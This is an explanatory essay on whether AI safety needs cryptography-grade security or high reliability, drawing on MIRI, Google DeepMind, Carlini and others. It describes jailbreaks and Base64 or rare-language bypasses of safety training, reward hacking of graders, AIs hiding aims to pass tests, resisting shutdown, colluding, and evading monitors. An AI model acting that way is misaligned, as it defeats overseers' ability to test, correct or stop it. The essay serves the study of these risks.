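# Whether AI safety needs security as strong as cryptography, or only high reliability

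## What a security standard and a reliability standard each demand

AI safety aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, either through their own behaviour or through people who misuse them. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to behave well and add further safeguards, but the training and the safeguards sometimes fail. Researchers disagree about how much failure is acceptable as the systems grow more capable. Some hold that the safety of an advanced AI must survive any search for a weakness, as a good cipher does. Others think a very low failure rate is enough, because a well-trained AI would not look for ways around its own safeguards.

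Each side takes its standard from an older branch of engineering. A *reliability standard*, like those for aircraft engines and telephone exchanges, requires that a system rarely fail in ordinary use. A *security standard*, like those for locks, banking software and ciphers, requires that a system behave acceptably even on the inputs or situations that a capable search for failures would find. A system can meet a demanding reliability standard and still have almost no security.

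### Failure rates and findable failures

Engineers count reliability in nines: a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three nines, and one that succeeds 99.99999% of the time has seven. To estimate the figure, they take a sample of ordinary situations, run the system on each and count the failures. Machine learning grew up with the same habit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, described the field's traditional assumption that all training and test examples come independently from a single distribution, meaning one fixed pattern of how often each kind of case turns up. If real use follows that pattern too, the error rate on the test examples is a fair estimate of the error rate in use. In symbols:

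failure rate = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Here P(x) is the chance that ordinary use produces the input x, and F(x) is 1 if the system misbehaves on x and 0 otherwise. An input that never comes up in ordinary use adds nothing to the sum, even if the system would misbehave on it.

The reliability estimate goes wrong under *distribution shift*, a systematic difference between the situations in the tests and those in which the system is later used. For example, a program that learned to recognise pedestrians from daytime photographs may do worse at night, even if nobody is searching for ways to make it fail. Engineers can respond by sampling night-time photographs as well, and they are still measuring a failure rate.

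A security standard drops the weights P(x) and depends on how hard it is to find any input with F(x) = 1. That difficulty is naturally measured by the hours, computing power, number of attempts and access to the system's inner workings that a searcher needs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI, devised an example that separates the two quantities. It comes from MIRI's fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A program accepts one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose 10^100 of them make the program do something its designer never intended, and a billion inputs arrive every second.

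The program misbehaves on a fraction 10^-2300 of its inputs. A machine that had run at that speed since the Big Bang would have processed about 4 × 10^26 inputs, and the chance that it had processed even one bad input would be around 10^-2273. The program has about 2,300 nines of reliability, and no reliability standard in use would reject it. But there are still an enormous number of bad inputs, and someone who understands how the program works may be able to construct one directly.

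A search may find bad inputs that random use would miss, but only if the system's structure helps locate them. If the bad inputs were scattered without any pattern, a searcher could only guess, and would fail just as random use does. Yudkowsky's example therefore proves that a failure rate and the difficulty of finding a failure can differ by thousands of orders of magnitude. He goes on to argue from it that advanced AI needs a security standard, but whether the two differ this much in a particular system depends on that system.

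Image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, can be far more reliable than they are secure. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini explained why in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to lower its error. An attacker leaves those numbers fixed and uses the same calculation to find changes to the picture's pixels that raise the error, so anyone who can train such a model can attack it. In Carlini's example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but after a change too slight for people to notice, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence. He also tested a defence from a leading security conference. Its model was reliable on ordinary test pictures, classifying 92% correctly, and its designers' own attack had raised its accuracy instead of lowering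 it. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character of code, and the model's accuracy under attack, which measures its security, fell to 5%.

*Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 Cambridge paper by Anderson and Needham, draws this distinction by contrasting "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong by accident, with Satan's, where a hostile opponent controls the network and returns wrong answers at the worst possible moment. In one of its cases, a large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that cash machines could check it while the mainframe was busy overnight. The encrypted PIN was not linked to the account number. An honest customer would never notice this, but a thief noticed and used a card-writing machine to put somebody else's account number on his own card. He then typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money.

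Such flaws can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1978 Needham co-designed a protocol in which two computers exchange three short messages to prove their identities to each other. It took seventeen years for anyone to notice that if Alice opens a session with a dishonest Charlie, he can relay her messages to Bob and pass himself off as Alice. Honest traffic would never have exposed the flaw, because honest users do not relay messages in that way. Adding the parties' names to the messages fixed it.

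Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment and mathematics, states the difference in logical terms. An engineer building a bridge needs to find a design that stands up (there exists a d such that d works). A security engineer needs a design that survives everything the opponents can think of (there exists a d such that, for every attack a within their reach, d withstands a). The added "for every" makes success harder to achieve and to recognise, since the attacks a design has survived do not show that it will survive the next one.

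### How cryptography defines security

Cryptographers have the most exact answer to the "for every" problem. People trusted early ciphers on the basis of informal arguments until somebody broke them. A modern design now comes with two separate definitions, as Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. The definition of correctness covers what the system does when nobody interferes, and the definition of security is a game against an attacker.

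In a textbook game for encryption, a referee picks a secret key at random. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, and the referee flips a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands back the result. The attacker may also ask to see encryptions of other messages before guessing which of the two was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's *advantage* is defined as the probability of winning minus one half.

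The attacker may use any strategy, including ones nobody has thought of yet, but has only a limited amount of computation. Without that limit, an attacker could win by trying every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3 × 10^38. The definition requires that every attacker within the limit have a *negligible* advantage, one that shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the key length as the key grows. A longer key requires a little more computation from honest users but makes the attacker's task vastly harder. In practice, designers commonly aim for a chance of success around 2^-128.

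To show that a cipher meets the definition, cryptographers use a *reduction*. They suppose that some attacker wins the game with a worthwhile advantage, then prove that anyone with that attacker's program could turn it into a fast method for solving a famous mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. If no fast method for the problem exists, no such attacker exists.

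That "if" is a *hardness assumption*, an unproved claim that nobody can solve the problem quickly. As Arbital points out, mathematicians have good reasons to think factoring is hard for ordinary computers but no proof, and a quantum computer could do it fast. Researchers have also recently found new attacks on other such problems. The reduction still concentrates the doubt in a single problem, which experts can spend decades attacking instead of examining each new system separately.

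A proof also covers only the attacks that the game describes. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters that found the great majority of real security failures came from blunders in design and management, not from broken encryption. The makers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of money on each token but not the tariff, so customers could make tokens that set the price at a fraction of a cent per kilowatt-hour and run the meter almost forever.

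A requirement is *cryptography-grade* if it is a security standard with a formal definition of the attack, a proof based on stated assumptions, and a negligible chance that the attack succeeds. Most security engineering falls well short of that. For example, a company that hires skilled people to break into its network and fixes the weaknesses they find is working to a security standard, even though it has no proof that the network is secure.

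Villa and colleagues carry the cryptographic pattern over to AI systems. They assume a yes-or-no test, written φ, of whether a result is acceptable given the prompt and its context. A system is *p-complete* if its results pass the test with probability at least p whenever an efficient procedure that cannot see the model picks the prompts. In the security game an attacker picks them instead, with whatever powers the definition grants: seeing the model's internals, say, or slipping text into its training data. The attacker wins if the result fails the test, and the attacker's advantage is

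Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p)

The subtracted term is the failure rate the system is allowed without any attack. If a system has p = 0.999 and every permitted attacker has an advantage of at most 0.001, it fails at most 0.1% of the time without an attack and at most 0.2% of the time under one. Under this definition, security limits how far an attacker's search can raise the failure rate above the baseline set by the reliability requirement.

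The difficulty is defining φ. In the encryption game, nobody can dispute which message the referee encrypted. For a general-purpose AI, Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or useful. Carlini raised the same problem in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, asking what mathematical function equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Developers can hold an AI to a security standard, but they cannot state a cryptography-grade one until someone writes such a function, at least for some well-chosen kind of harm.

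### Attack success rates in three fields

In 2021 Carlini, then at Google, showed a slide that has become a common way to describe how far machine learning stood from cryptography. For each of three fields, it gives the attack success rate that practitioners aim for and the rate at which they call a system broken. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, Carlini credits the comparison to a keynote by David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. A later version, from a guest lecture in Boaz Barak's AI safety course at Harvard, adds everyday equivalents. The student Ege Cakar recorded them in a write-up of the class.

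| Field | Aim | Broken at | Everyday equivalents at Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 (1 in 3 × 10^38) | 2^-127 | Heat death of the universe, for both |
| Systems security | 2^-32 (1 in 4 billion) | 2^-20 (1 in a million) | Winning the lottery on your birthday; a car crash on the way to work |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 (1 in 2) | 2^0 (every time) | A coin coming up heads; always |

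The comparison predates 2021, and earlier versions differed. Evans (2017), in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces*, gave the same figures for cryptography and systems security but put machine learning at 2^-11 and 2^-6, with no threshold for "broken". He added a column on proofs, marked "required" for cryptography, "common" for systems security and "rare!" for machine learning. In the keynote that Carlini cites, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, Evans (2018) softened the machine learning entry to "making progress?". Carlini (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, showed the harsher version, with thresholds.

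The table's rows do not measure quite the same thing. Evans's 2017 column heading, the success probability of a random guess, suits a cipher key better than a classifier. The machine learning figures describe what researchers on image classifiers would accept around 2020, so they don't describe the safeguards on any current chatbot. The table is still useful as a record of attitudes. An attack on a cipher that succeeds with probability 2^-127 is useless in practice, because 2^127 guesses at a billion a second would take about 5 × 10^21 years. Cryptographers would still call the cipher broken, because someone has found a weakness that its designers did not know about.

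The history of MD5, which Cakar also records from the course, is a reason for such strictness. MD5 is a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short fingerprint of fixed length. There are more possible files than fingerprints, so some files must share one, and a hash function fails when somebody can find such a pair in practice. MD5 dates from 1991, and in 1993 researchers found a partial flaw in an internal component, which many people dismissed as academic. By 2004 a cluster of computers could produce two matching files in an hour, and by 2006 a laptop could do it in a minute. In 2012 investigators discovered that the Flame malware had used the weakness to forge a Microsoft certificate.

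Cryptography and machine learning differ in how they test claims as well as in the numbers they accept. Carlini, by then at Anthropic, told the Harvard class that a cryptographer would "get desk rejected", meaning rejected without peer review, for offering a few hours of failed attempts by people on Twitter to break a system as evidence. He said security tests in machine learning were still at about that level.

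### Who or what does the searching

A security standard assumes that some process is selecting the rare situations in which a system misbehaves. Such a process, called *adverse optimisation*, need not have a hostile mind behind it. In MIRI's dialogue, the security professional says that what matters "isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". In AI, adverse optimisation can come from quite different sources, and people who argue about AI and security often have different ones in mind.

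The most familiar adversary is a person attacking the safeguards. They might write a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Unless the developer has released the model's internals, this outsider can only send inputs and look at outputs, and the developer can watch for suspicious patterns, close accounts and fix weaknesses as it finds them.

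In another situation the AI itself is the adversary. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, calls this misalignment and separates it from misuse by people. Its example is an AI that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but which stand up to human checking. A *misaligned* AI pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It may know a great deal about its own safeguards and can choose when to act, so good behaviour during a test is weaker evidence than it would be from a machine with no aims. The paper's main defence is to train the model not to have such aims. The second is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, like a bank employee with access to the vault, and to limit and monitor what it can do.

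Selection can find rare faults even without an adversary. Suppose an automatic grader scores a model's answers and wildly overrates one in a million. A developer who checks a thousand random answers will probably never see the fault, but a training process that generates ten million answers and reinforces the highest-scoring one will almost certainly pick an overrated answer. Arbital gives another example. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art. But the AI could earn more reward by arranging to receive long encrypted streams of zeros and then revealing the key, which would let it compress seemingly random data to almost nothing.

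Shah and colleagues separate these from ordinary accidents, which they call mistakes. In a mistake, an AI causes harm without realising it, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. They argue that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk when there is no adversary. That is reasonable for random errors, but it does not automatically apply to the faulty grader. No adversary is involved there either, but training pushes the model towards the rare cases that random tests miss.

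Definitions from computer security can obscure these distinctions. Villa and colleagues define security as concerning malicious actors other than the model, and safety as concerning harm from the model's own inabilities. A capable AI with its own aims fits neither definition. Their security game also excludes it, because the attacker chooses the inputs and the model only responds.

Testing a model against attackers can also provide some evidence about its reliability. Carlini argued in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers are useful even to people who worry only about chance, because if someone who is trying hard cannot make a model misbehave, random events will not either. This argument holds only to the extent that the attacker's search covers the cases chance could produce, so a weak attacker's failure proves little. A successful jailbreak shows that a bad input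 exists and that a person could find it, but not how often ordinary users will stumble on that input or whether the model has any tendency to seek it out.

Villa and colleagues describe a weakness in safety training, most of which developers do in English and a few other common languages. The model also understands rarer languages and encodings such as Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, so a harmful request in one of those forms may get past training that would have stopped it in English. Someone who speaks a rare language might run into this gap by accident once in a great many conversations, but an attacker who has heard of it can use it on the first try.

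## The case that advanced AI needs a security standard

The best-known case for holding advanced AI to a security standard comes from MIRI, chiefly Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, its president. They expect companies to build a *superintelligence*, an AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task, and they believe that one built with present methods would kill everyone. Their argument depends mainly on the claims that a powerful AI's own problem-solving will find the flaws in its design even if nobody is attacking it, and that nobody will get to try again after the first disastrous failure.

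### Blocking attacks or removing assumptions

Coral, the security professional in Yudkowsky's dialogue for MIRI, thinks most careful programmers have learned only the easier half of security work, which is to imagine attacks and block them one by one. She calls this ordinary paranoia. The harder half is to find the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesign the system so that it no longer needs them.

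Her example is a computer that checks passwords. The simplest design keeps everyone's password in a file, and a paranoid programmer hides the file in a specially protected part of the disk. The users are safe only as long as nobody reads it. If the programmer encrypts the file, the computer still has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and a thief can steal the key too. The computer can still reconstruct every password, and an attacker might trick it into doing so.

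A better design stores only a hash of each password, which is the output of a one-way function that nobody can feasibly reverse. At each login, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. Somebody who steals the file has nothing that the login screen will accept, so the designer no longer needs to assume that the file is unreadable. Coral would still protect the file in case the hash function has a secret weakness, but only as a second line of defence.

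Her listener, a philanthropist called Amber, had thought that hiding the file and its key in two different places would do nearly as well. Coral asks why she does not hide seven keys. Suppose that a thief has a 1 in 10 chance of finding any one of them. If the seven chances were independent, the thief would find them all one time in ten million. But the true figure is

P(all seven) = P(first two) × P(other five, given the first two)

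and the last factor is close to 1, because a thief who has found two hidden keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly. Seven keys are therefore little better than two. They may even be worse, since each hiding place needs extra code, and any of that code may contain the bug that exposes the disk.

For the same reason, Coral doesn't trust an amateur's scheme of encrypting a message with twenty home-made codes in a row in the hope that at least one will hold. She expects an intern at the US National Security Agency to break all twenty in an afternoon. She wants one main defence that works, and "a simple, solid story about why the system is secure". She welcomes further layers behind it if they do not make the whole system harder to understand.

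Some companies used to send customers email from donotreply@donotreply.com, although they did not own the domain. They made the seemingly harmless assumption that replies would reach nobody. Then somebody registered the domain and began receiving their misdirected mail, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have tried to predict what might arrive at that address, but they would not have needed to if they had used one they controlled.

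Coral suggests writing down the reasons for believing that a system is safe as plain factual claims, not as restatements of the hoped-for result. Instead of "Nobody can guess the password", she would write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which makes it as hard to guess as a random choice among 2^50 possibilities, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion tries. The limit on tries depends on smaller claims: the system rejects guesses less than a second apart on the same connection, an attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the attacker gets at most about 780 billion guesses.

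Even with a trillion guesses per attack, an attacker would find a given password only about once in 1,100 attacks. That is a much higher chance of success than the 2^-128 of cryptography, but an engineer can check every number used to calculate it. Yudkowsky wants to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with claims of this sort. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) In his own attempt, he claims that training will only produce networks within some set Q, all of which have some property P that rules out killing the programmers. He does not specify Q or P, and he concedes that the claim is still too vague.

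### How search finds flaws without an enemy

Unlike a password system, which thieves try to break, a newly built AI may have no attacker. MIRI argues that the AI's own search for solutions can supply the adverse optimisation that an attacker otherwise would.

In a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) illustrated this with the Disney film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares treats the broom as a program that scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not, and that chooses the action with the highest expected score, which is the probability that the cauldron is full. A person would stop at 99.9%, but the program can still raise its expected score slightly by fetching more water in case the cauldron leaks, and it loses no points for flooding the workshop. Resisting anyone who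 tries to stop it can also raise its expected score, because the cauldron is less likely to be full if the broom is stopped.

Soares takes the general form of the problem from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook. When a system optimises over n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. The designers are unlikely to have tested such extremes, because ordinary use would never reach them.

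Soares has also compared the problem to a program with a dozen flaws, each harmless in ordinary use, that an attacker combines to break in. Random testing would almost never reveal the danger. If each flaw appears by chance in one session out of a thousand, independently of the others, all twelve will appear together in one session out of 10^36, but an attacker who knows about them can trigger them all in a single session. Soares thinks a powerful AI could produce such combinations without hostile intent, because the highest-scoring solutions to a problem are often ones its designers never imagined.

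Developers train a modern AI instead of writing its aims by hand as Mickey did, so the argument also depends on the claim that training may not produce the aims they intended. Soares cites human evolution as evidence. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but people came to care about love, beauty and good food for their own sake, and they used contraception once they had it. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise have aims that lead it to act helpfully in familiar situations but differently when new options appear.

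Evolution is a single case, and in some ways an unhelpful one. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, points out that no engineer could pause evolution, run clever tests and change course. AI developers can do all of that. The AI researchers Rohin Shah and Quintin Pope also dispute that the comparison with security applies to well-trained models.

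### An AI that does not want to do harm

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier distinguished cryptography that will keep out your kid sister from cryptography that will keep out major governments. Yudkowsky adds a third level, security that would prevent a superintelligence from getting what it wants, and calls it unobtainable. Even if engineers achieved it, they would have great difficulty knowing that they had. For example, a superintelligence that can talk to people can probably manipulate them, however strong the technical barriers around it are.

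He therefore focuses mainly on making an AI that does not want to do harm, and treats containment and monitoring as a fallback. Yudkowsky and Soares use "want" for any system that reliably acts to bring something about, as a chess program acts to win, whether or not it has feelings.

Yudkowsky does not ask for a cryptography-grade guarantee either. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), he denies that MIRI ever hoped to prove an AI safe, and says that mathematics cannot do so even in principle. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.) In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay that MIRI republished, he says he would accept an AI that performs some vital task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That threshold is well short of one nine of reliability, or 90%. He thinks nearly all the difficulty is in getting from certain disaster to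 any real chance of survival, and that a project that got that far could cut the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

He also thinks the problem can be solved. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, humanity could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. MIRI's security standard, then, mainly places demands on the reasoning behind a design, and it has no numerical target like the ones cryptographers use.

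In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky asks designers what their AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do something terrible, he counts that as a bug, even if the AI is far too weak to do it now. He compares this to rocket software that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. Even if no such alignment were due for a century, NASA's engineers would conclude that the program handles some general case wrongly, and would fix it.

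The test removes assumptions from an AI's design, as hashing did from the password system. A team might plan to watch its AI for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button if one occurs. That plan assumes the gains will be slow enough for people to notice and react. Yudkowsky would have the AI detect any new ability that nobody has approved, stop, and wait for permission, so that the speed of the gain would not matter. He would also give the AI a list of permitted plans instead of forbidden ones, because a list of forbidden plans works only if the people who write it foresee every bad plan. Yudkowsky accepts that the detector or the list may still have faults, but he thinks that is a better problem to have than a system that hurts people even when it works as intended.

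Nobody can make a real AI omnipotent, so designers have to answer the omnipotence test by reasoning about how the system works. They cannot yet do that for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as a reason not to build more powerful models. A critic could reply that the test was made for hand-designed programs and gives developers of trained models little guidance.

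Yudkowsky also proposes a *non-adversarial principle* that designers should ensure an AI and its human operators never come into conflict. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* (2017), he applies this to each safeguard. If engineers want an off switch, they should first ask how to build an AI that does not mind people using it, and only later how to guard the switch. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* extends the principle to what an AI searches for. Ideally, the AI runs only searches whose success would be harmless. If developers have not finished making the AI safe, it should not search at all. Ensuring that a harmful search finds nothing is only a fallback.

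Even an off button is harder to build than it sounds. Soares wanted operators to be able to switch the AI between working and suspending itself, and he wanted the AI to have an incentive to keep the button working but none to influence which setting they choose. One idea is to reward the broom for filling the cauldron while the button is off and for suspending itself while the button is on. But then the broom has an incentive to press the button or block it, depending on which reward is easier to get. Another idea is to adjust the rewards so that both button positions always have the same expected value. The broom then leaves the button alone, but it also acts as if nobody will ever press it, so it would approve a software update that deletes the button as unused code.

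In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky reported that MIRI had tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an AI that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down. MIRI's own first line of defence therefore lacks a worked-out design. The failure does not prove that language models will resist being turned off, because Soares's examples are programs that maximise an expected score, and a language model need not work like that.

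### A first attempt that nobody can repeat

Attackers break into even well-designed operating systems, so ordinary computer security depends heavily on repairing systems after they fail. *AGI Ruin* argues that this will stop working once an AI is capable of killing everyone. Yudkowsky calls the first use of such an AI the "first critical try". Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but if the critical try goes badly enough, nobody will be left to learn from it. He thinks building only weak AIs won't avoid the problem, because somebody else will eventually build a strong one.

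Learning from weaker systems is difficult because of distribution shift. People can safely test an AI only while it could not overpower them, and that condition no longer holds for a more powerful system. If the AI being tested reasons well, it will know that it could not overpower them. Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Even a thief may return the ten dollars and wait for the larger loan. A failure rate measured on small loans covers only situations in which a thief would gain little by stealing, so it is weak evidence of what happens when there is a fortune to gain.

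Developers could try to produce the dangerous problems early, in the lab. Yudkowsky agrees this would help if they foresee all the problems, produce them in advance, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system, but he doubts they will do all three. For example, an AI that hides its aims may not appear until AIs are quite capable. He guesses about half the problems of superintelligence would first appear later still, when an AI might be concealing them. He also expects that training an AI not to attempt a takeover in a toy setting would produce superficial fixes that fail in a much more intelligent system. These are predictions rather than experimental results.

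*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the book that Kraus reviewed, presents the argument to a general audience. Its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe. According to Kraus, Chapter 10 compares this task to three kinds of engineering. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can accelerate itself faster than operators can respond, and the margin between a working reactor and a runaway one may be narrow. Computer defences have to withstand unusual cases chosen by a clever opponent, which here might be the AI.

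*Irretrievability* describes two space probes in detail, one of which is NASA's Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s. Its engineers had designed it to receive new software by radio, and in November 1982 they sent an update to preserve its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that being able to repair a system does not give its engineers a second chance if a fault can destroy that ability.

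NASA lost contact with its $813 million Mars Observer spacecraft in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The leading explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked through a valve during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had earlier missions to learn from, had test chambers and understood the physics very well, but no ground test could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand the inside of their models far less well than NASA understood space.

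No opponent was looking for weaknesses in either probe, so the two losses support a demand for extreme reliability and caution when nobody can repair a mistake, but not for a security standard. Only the comparison with computer security supports the claim that something will search for weak points. If that claim is right, the lack of a second chance makes the problem much worse, because developers cannot wait for a break-in and then fix the hole.

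### How much weaker AIs can teach

Kraus doubts that there will be a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first AI that could kill everyone. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be expecting a sudden leap, like the one that took human intelligence far beyond that of chimpanzees. Without such a leap, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online material that an AI people can safely test operates "under a different regime" from one that could kill them, just as a spacecraft on Earth faces different conditions from one near Mars.

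Gradual progress answers part of this reply. It would make the last safe AI and the first dangerous one similar in ability, so safety methods that worked on the first would be more likely to work on the second. But at some point a takeover would still go from hopeless to feasible, and an AI that had been waiting for that moment might change its behaviour even if its abilities had barely grown.

Kraus also questions whether a misaligned AI would win, since intelligence is not the same as power, and companies could guard their models better or set cheap, fast AIs to watch the stronger ones for signs of malice. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) defines a critical try as beginning when AIs could disempower humanity if they chose to. He thinks society might prevent any single AI from reaching that position by keeping the rest of the world strong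 enough to resist it. Preventing a group of AIs from reaching it together would be harder, because the defences against one powerful AI would probably depend on other AIs, which might join it. Yudkowsky expects that several superintelligences would make a deal among themselves and leave humanity out. He adds that people would get only one chance to test a plan that relies on superintelligences to restrain each other.

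Carlsmith distinguishes how likely a mistake is from whether it would allow a second try. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try, because the drinker couldn't try again if it contained deadly poison, but nobody worries because it almost certainly doesn't. People have also managed difficult things at the first attempt, such as landing on the Moon, after learning enough from safer rehearsals. Developers might likewise catch a weaker AI in a failed attempt to seize power and learn from that.

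Yudkowsky answered arguments of this kind in *Irretrievability*. He says he never denied the value of experiments, which *AGI Ruin* confirms, but he claims that developers will not learn enough from them. France faced a similar problem in the Second World War, which it entered with the experience of the First and a costly line of border forts, the Maginot Line. Its army could learn from losing a skirmish, but when the Germans came through the Ardennes forest in 1940, France fell before it could apply the lesson.

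In the comments on *Irretrievability*, several readers agreed that this narrowed the dispute without settling it. One argued that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker AIs will still hold for stronger ones, and that this can't be worked out from historical analogies. Carlsmith thinks much depends on whether the AIs would work against the tests. An AI with no hidden aims can be studied like a probe in a vacuum chamber, where the worry is that the chamber differs from space. An AI that is trying to look safe is an adversary, so the test results are only as reliable as the test's security against it.

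## The case that a well-trained AI needs reliability, not security

If an AI has no hidden aims, developers don't need to secure their tests against it. Some researchers who take the risk of catastrophe seriously therefore want developers to concentrate on training AIs that never become adversaries, and on making that training fail very rarely. MIRI shares the first aim, since its first line of defence is an AI that does not want to do harm. They disagree about how hard such an AI is to build and whether computer security is a good guide to building it.

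### Not building the adversary

In 2019 Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety strategy, argued in an online discussion that understanding AI better is good for safety even if it also speeds up progress. He said that in AI, as in other engineering, people get things that do what they want by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, replied in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019) that this is not enough if something much more capable than the engineers is looking for flaws.

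Pace thinks a faulty AI might competently pursue the wrong aim, whereas a faulty program usually crashes or does something silly. He compares such an AI to a badly built bridge that searches for its own weak points, hides them from the engineers until it can collapse all at once, and then destroys every other bridge in the world. He bases this concern on an argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that training searches a vast number of ways of behaving and keeps the ones that score well. An AI that wanted influence would also score well, because a high score is a good way to gain influence, so the score alone cannot distinguish it from an AI with the intended aims.

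Pace doubts that a partial view of a model's workings would solve this. Suppose that prison guards start watching office block 17, where prisoners do odd jobs. The guards can reward good work there and punish anyone who starts a tunnel, so the prison gets more useful work done, but prisoners who want to escape will dig in block 18 instead. Shah added, in a summary of Pace's post, that developers who use such tools during training will select for models whose bad reasoning the tools cannot detect.

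Shah agreed that a system facing a powerful adversary needs security, but he thought "we can just not build powerful adversarial optimizers". He would train AIs to try to do what people want, and if that failed, he would keep them weak or not build them. He thought that securing a system against a hostile AI far more capable than its makers should be the last resort.

He listed several ways the world might avoid that situation. People could agree not to build the most powerful systems. Capable AIs might turn out to have no explicit goals, much as people often seem unsure of theirs. AIs might make people more capable, as the internet did, so that no AI gets far ahead of them. Developers could learn to keep a slightly smarter AI safe, use it to help design the next one, and repeat the process. Makeshift repairs might even be enough, though he did not like that argument.

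Shah accepted that any of these plans would take some security-like thinking. For example, developers who rely on a detector to warn them that an AI is becoming an adversary need to be very confident in the detector. But at that stage nothing is trying to fool it. The danger is that the detector fails by chance, an adversary develops, and the adversary then makes the failure hard to correct. Shah concluded that developers need very low failure rates in the absence of adverse optimisation, which is a reliability standard. He did not say how low the rates should be.

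His optimism depended on AI improving gradually. He said his beliefs would change radically if he became convinced that there would be a sudden jump in ability. If progress was gradual, he hoped that unexpected failures would happen while they were still survivable, and that developers would learn from each one what they had not thought to check.

He also expected powerful AIs to differ from Soares's broom. An AI that pursued one simple goal would break common-sense rules so often that it would be useless long before it reached human level. Developers would have to build AIs that understood those rules, and such AIs would probably be unsure exactly what people wanted. Extreme outcomes tend to be good for only a few goals, so an AI unsure of its goal has a reason to avoid them.

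Suppose the broom assigns a 90% chance that only a full cauldron matters, and a 10% chance that a flood matters too and is as bad as a full cauldron is good. Fetching more water raises the chance of a full cauldron by 0.1 percentage points, an expected gain of 0.001. But it also floods the workshop, an expected loss of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the broom stops. If it gave the second possibility less than a 0.1% chance, it would carry on. This protection therefore depends on training the AI to take the right possibilities seriously.

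Shah's last argument relied on a "broad basin of corrigibility". A *corrigible* AI lets people correct it. An AI that is roughly corrigible might help its developers fix its remaining faults, much as a ball released anywhere inside a wide bowl rolls to the bottom, so they would not need to get everything right at the start. Shah pointed out that it is easy to work out that people do not want to die, and that respecting this preference rules out many extreme outcomes. However, an AI could know about the preference without caring about it, and nobody has proved that the basin is broad.

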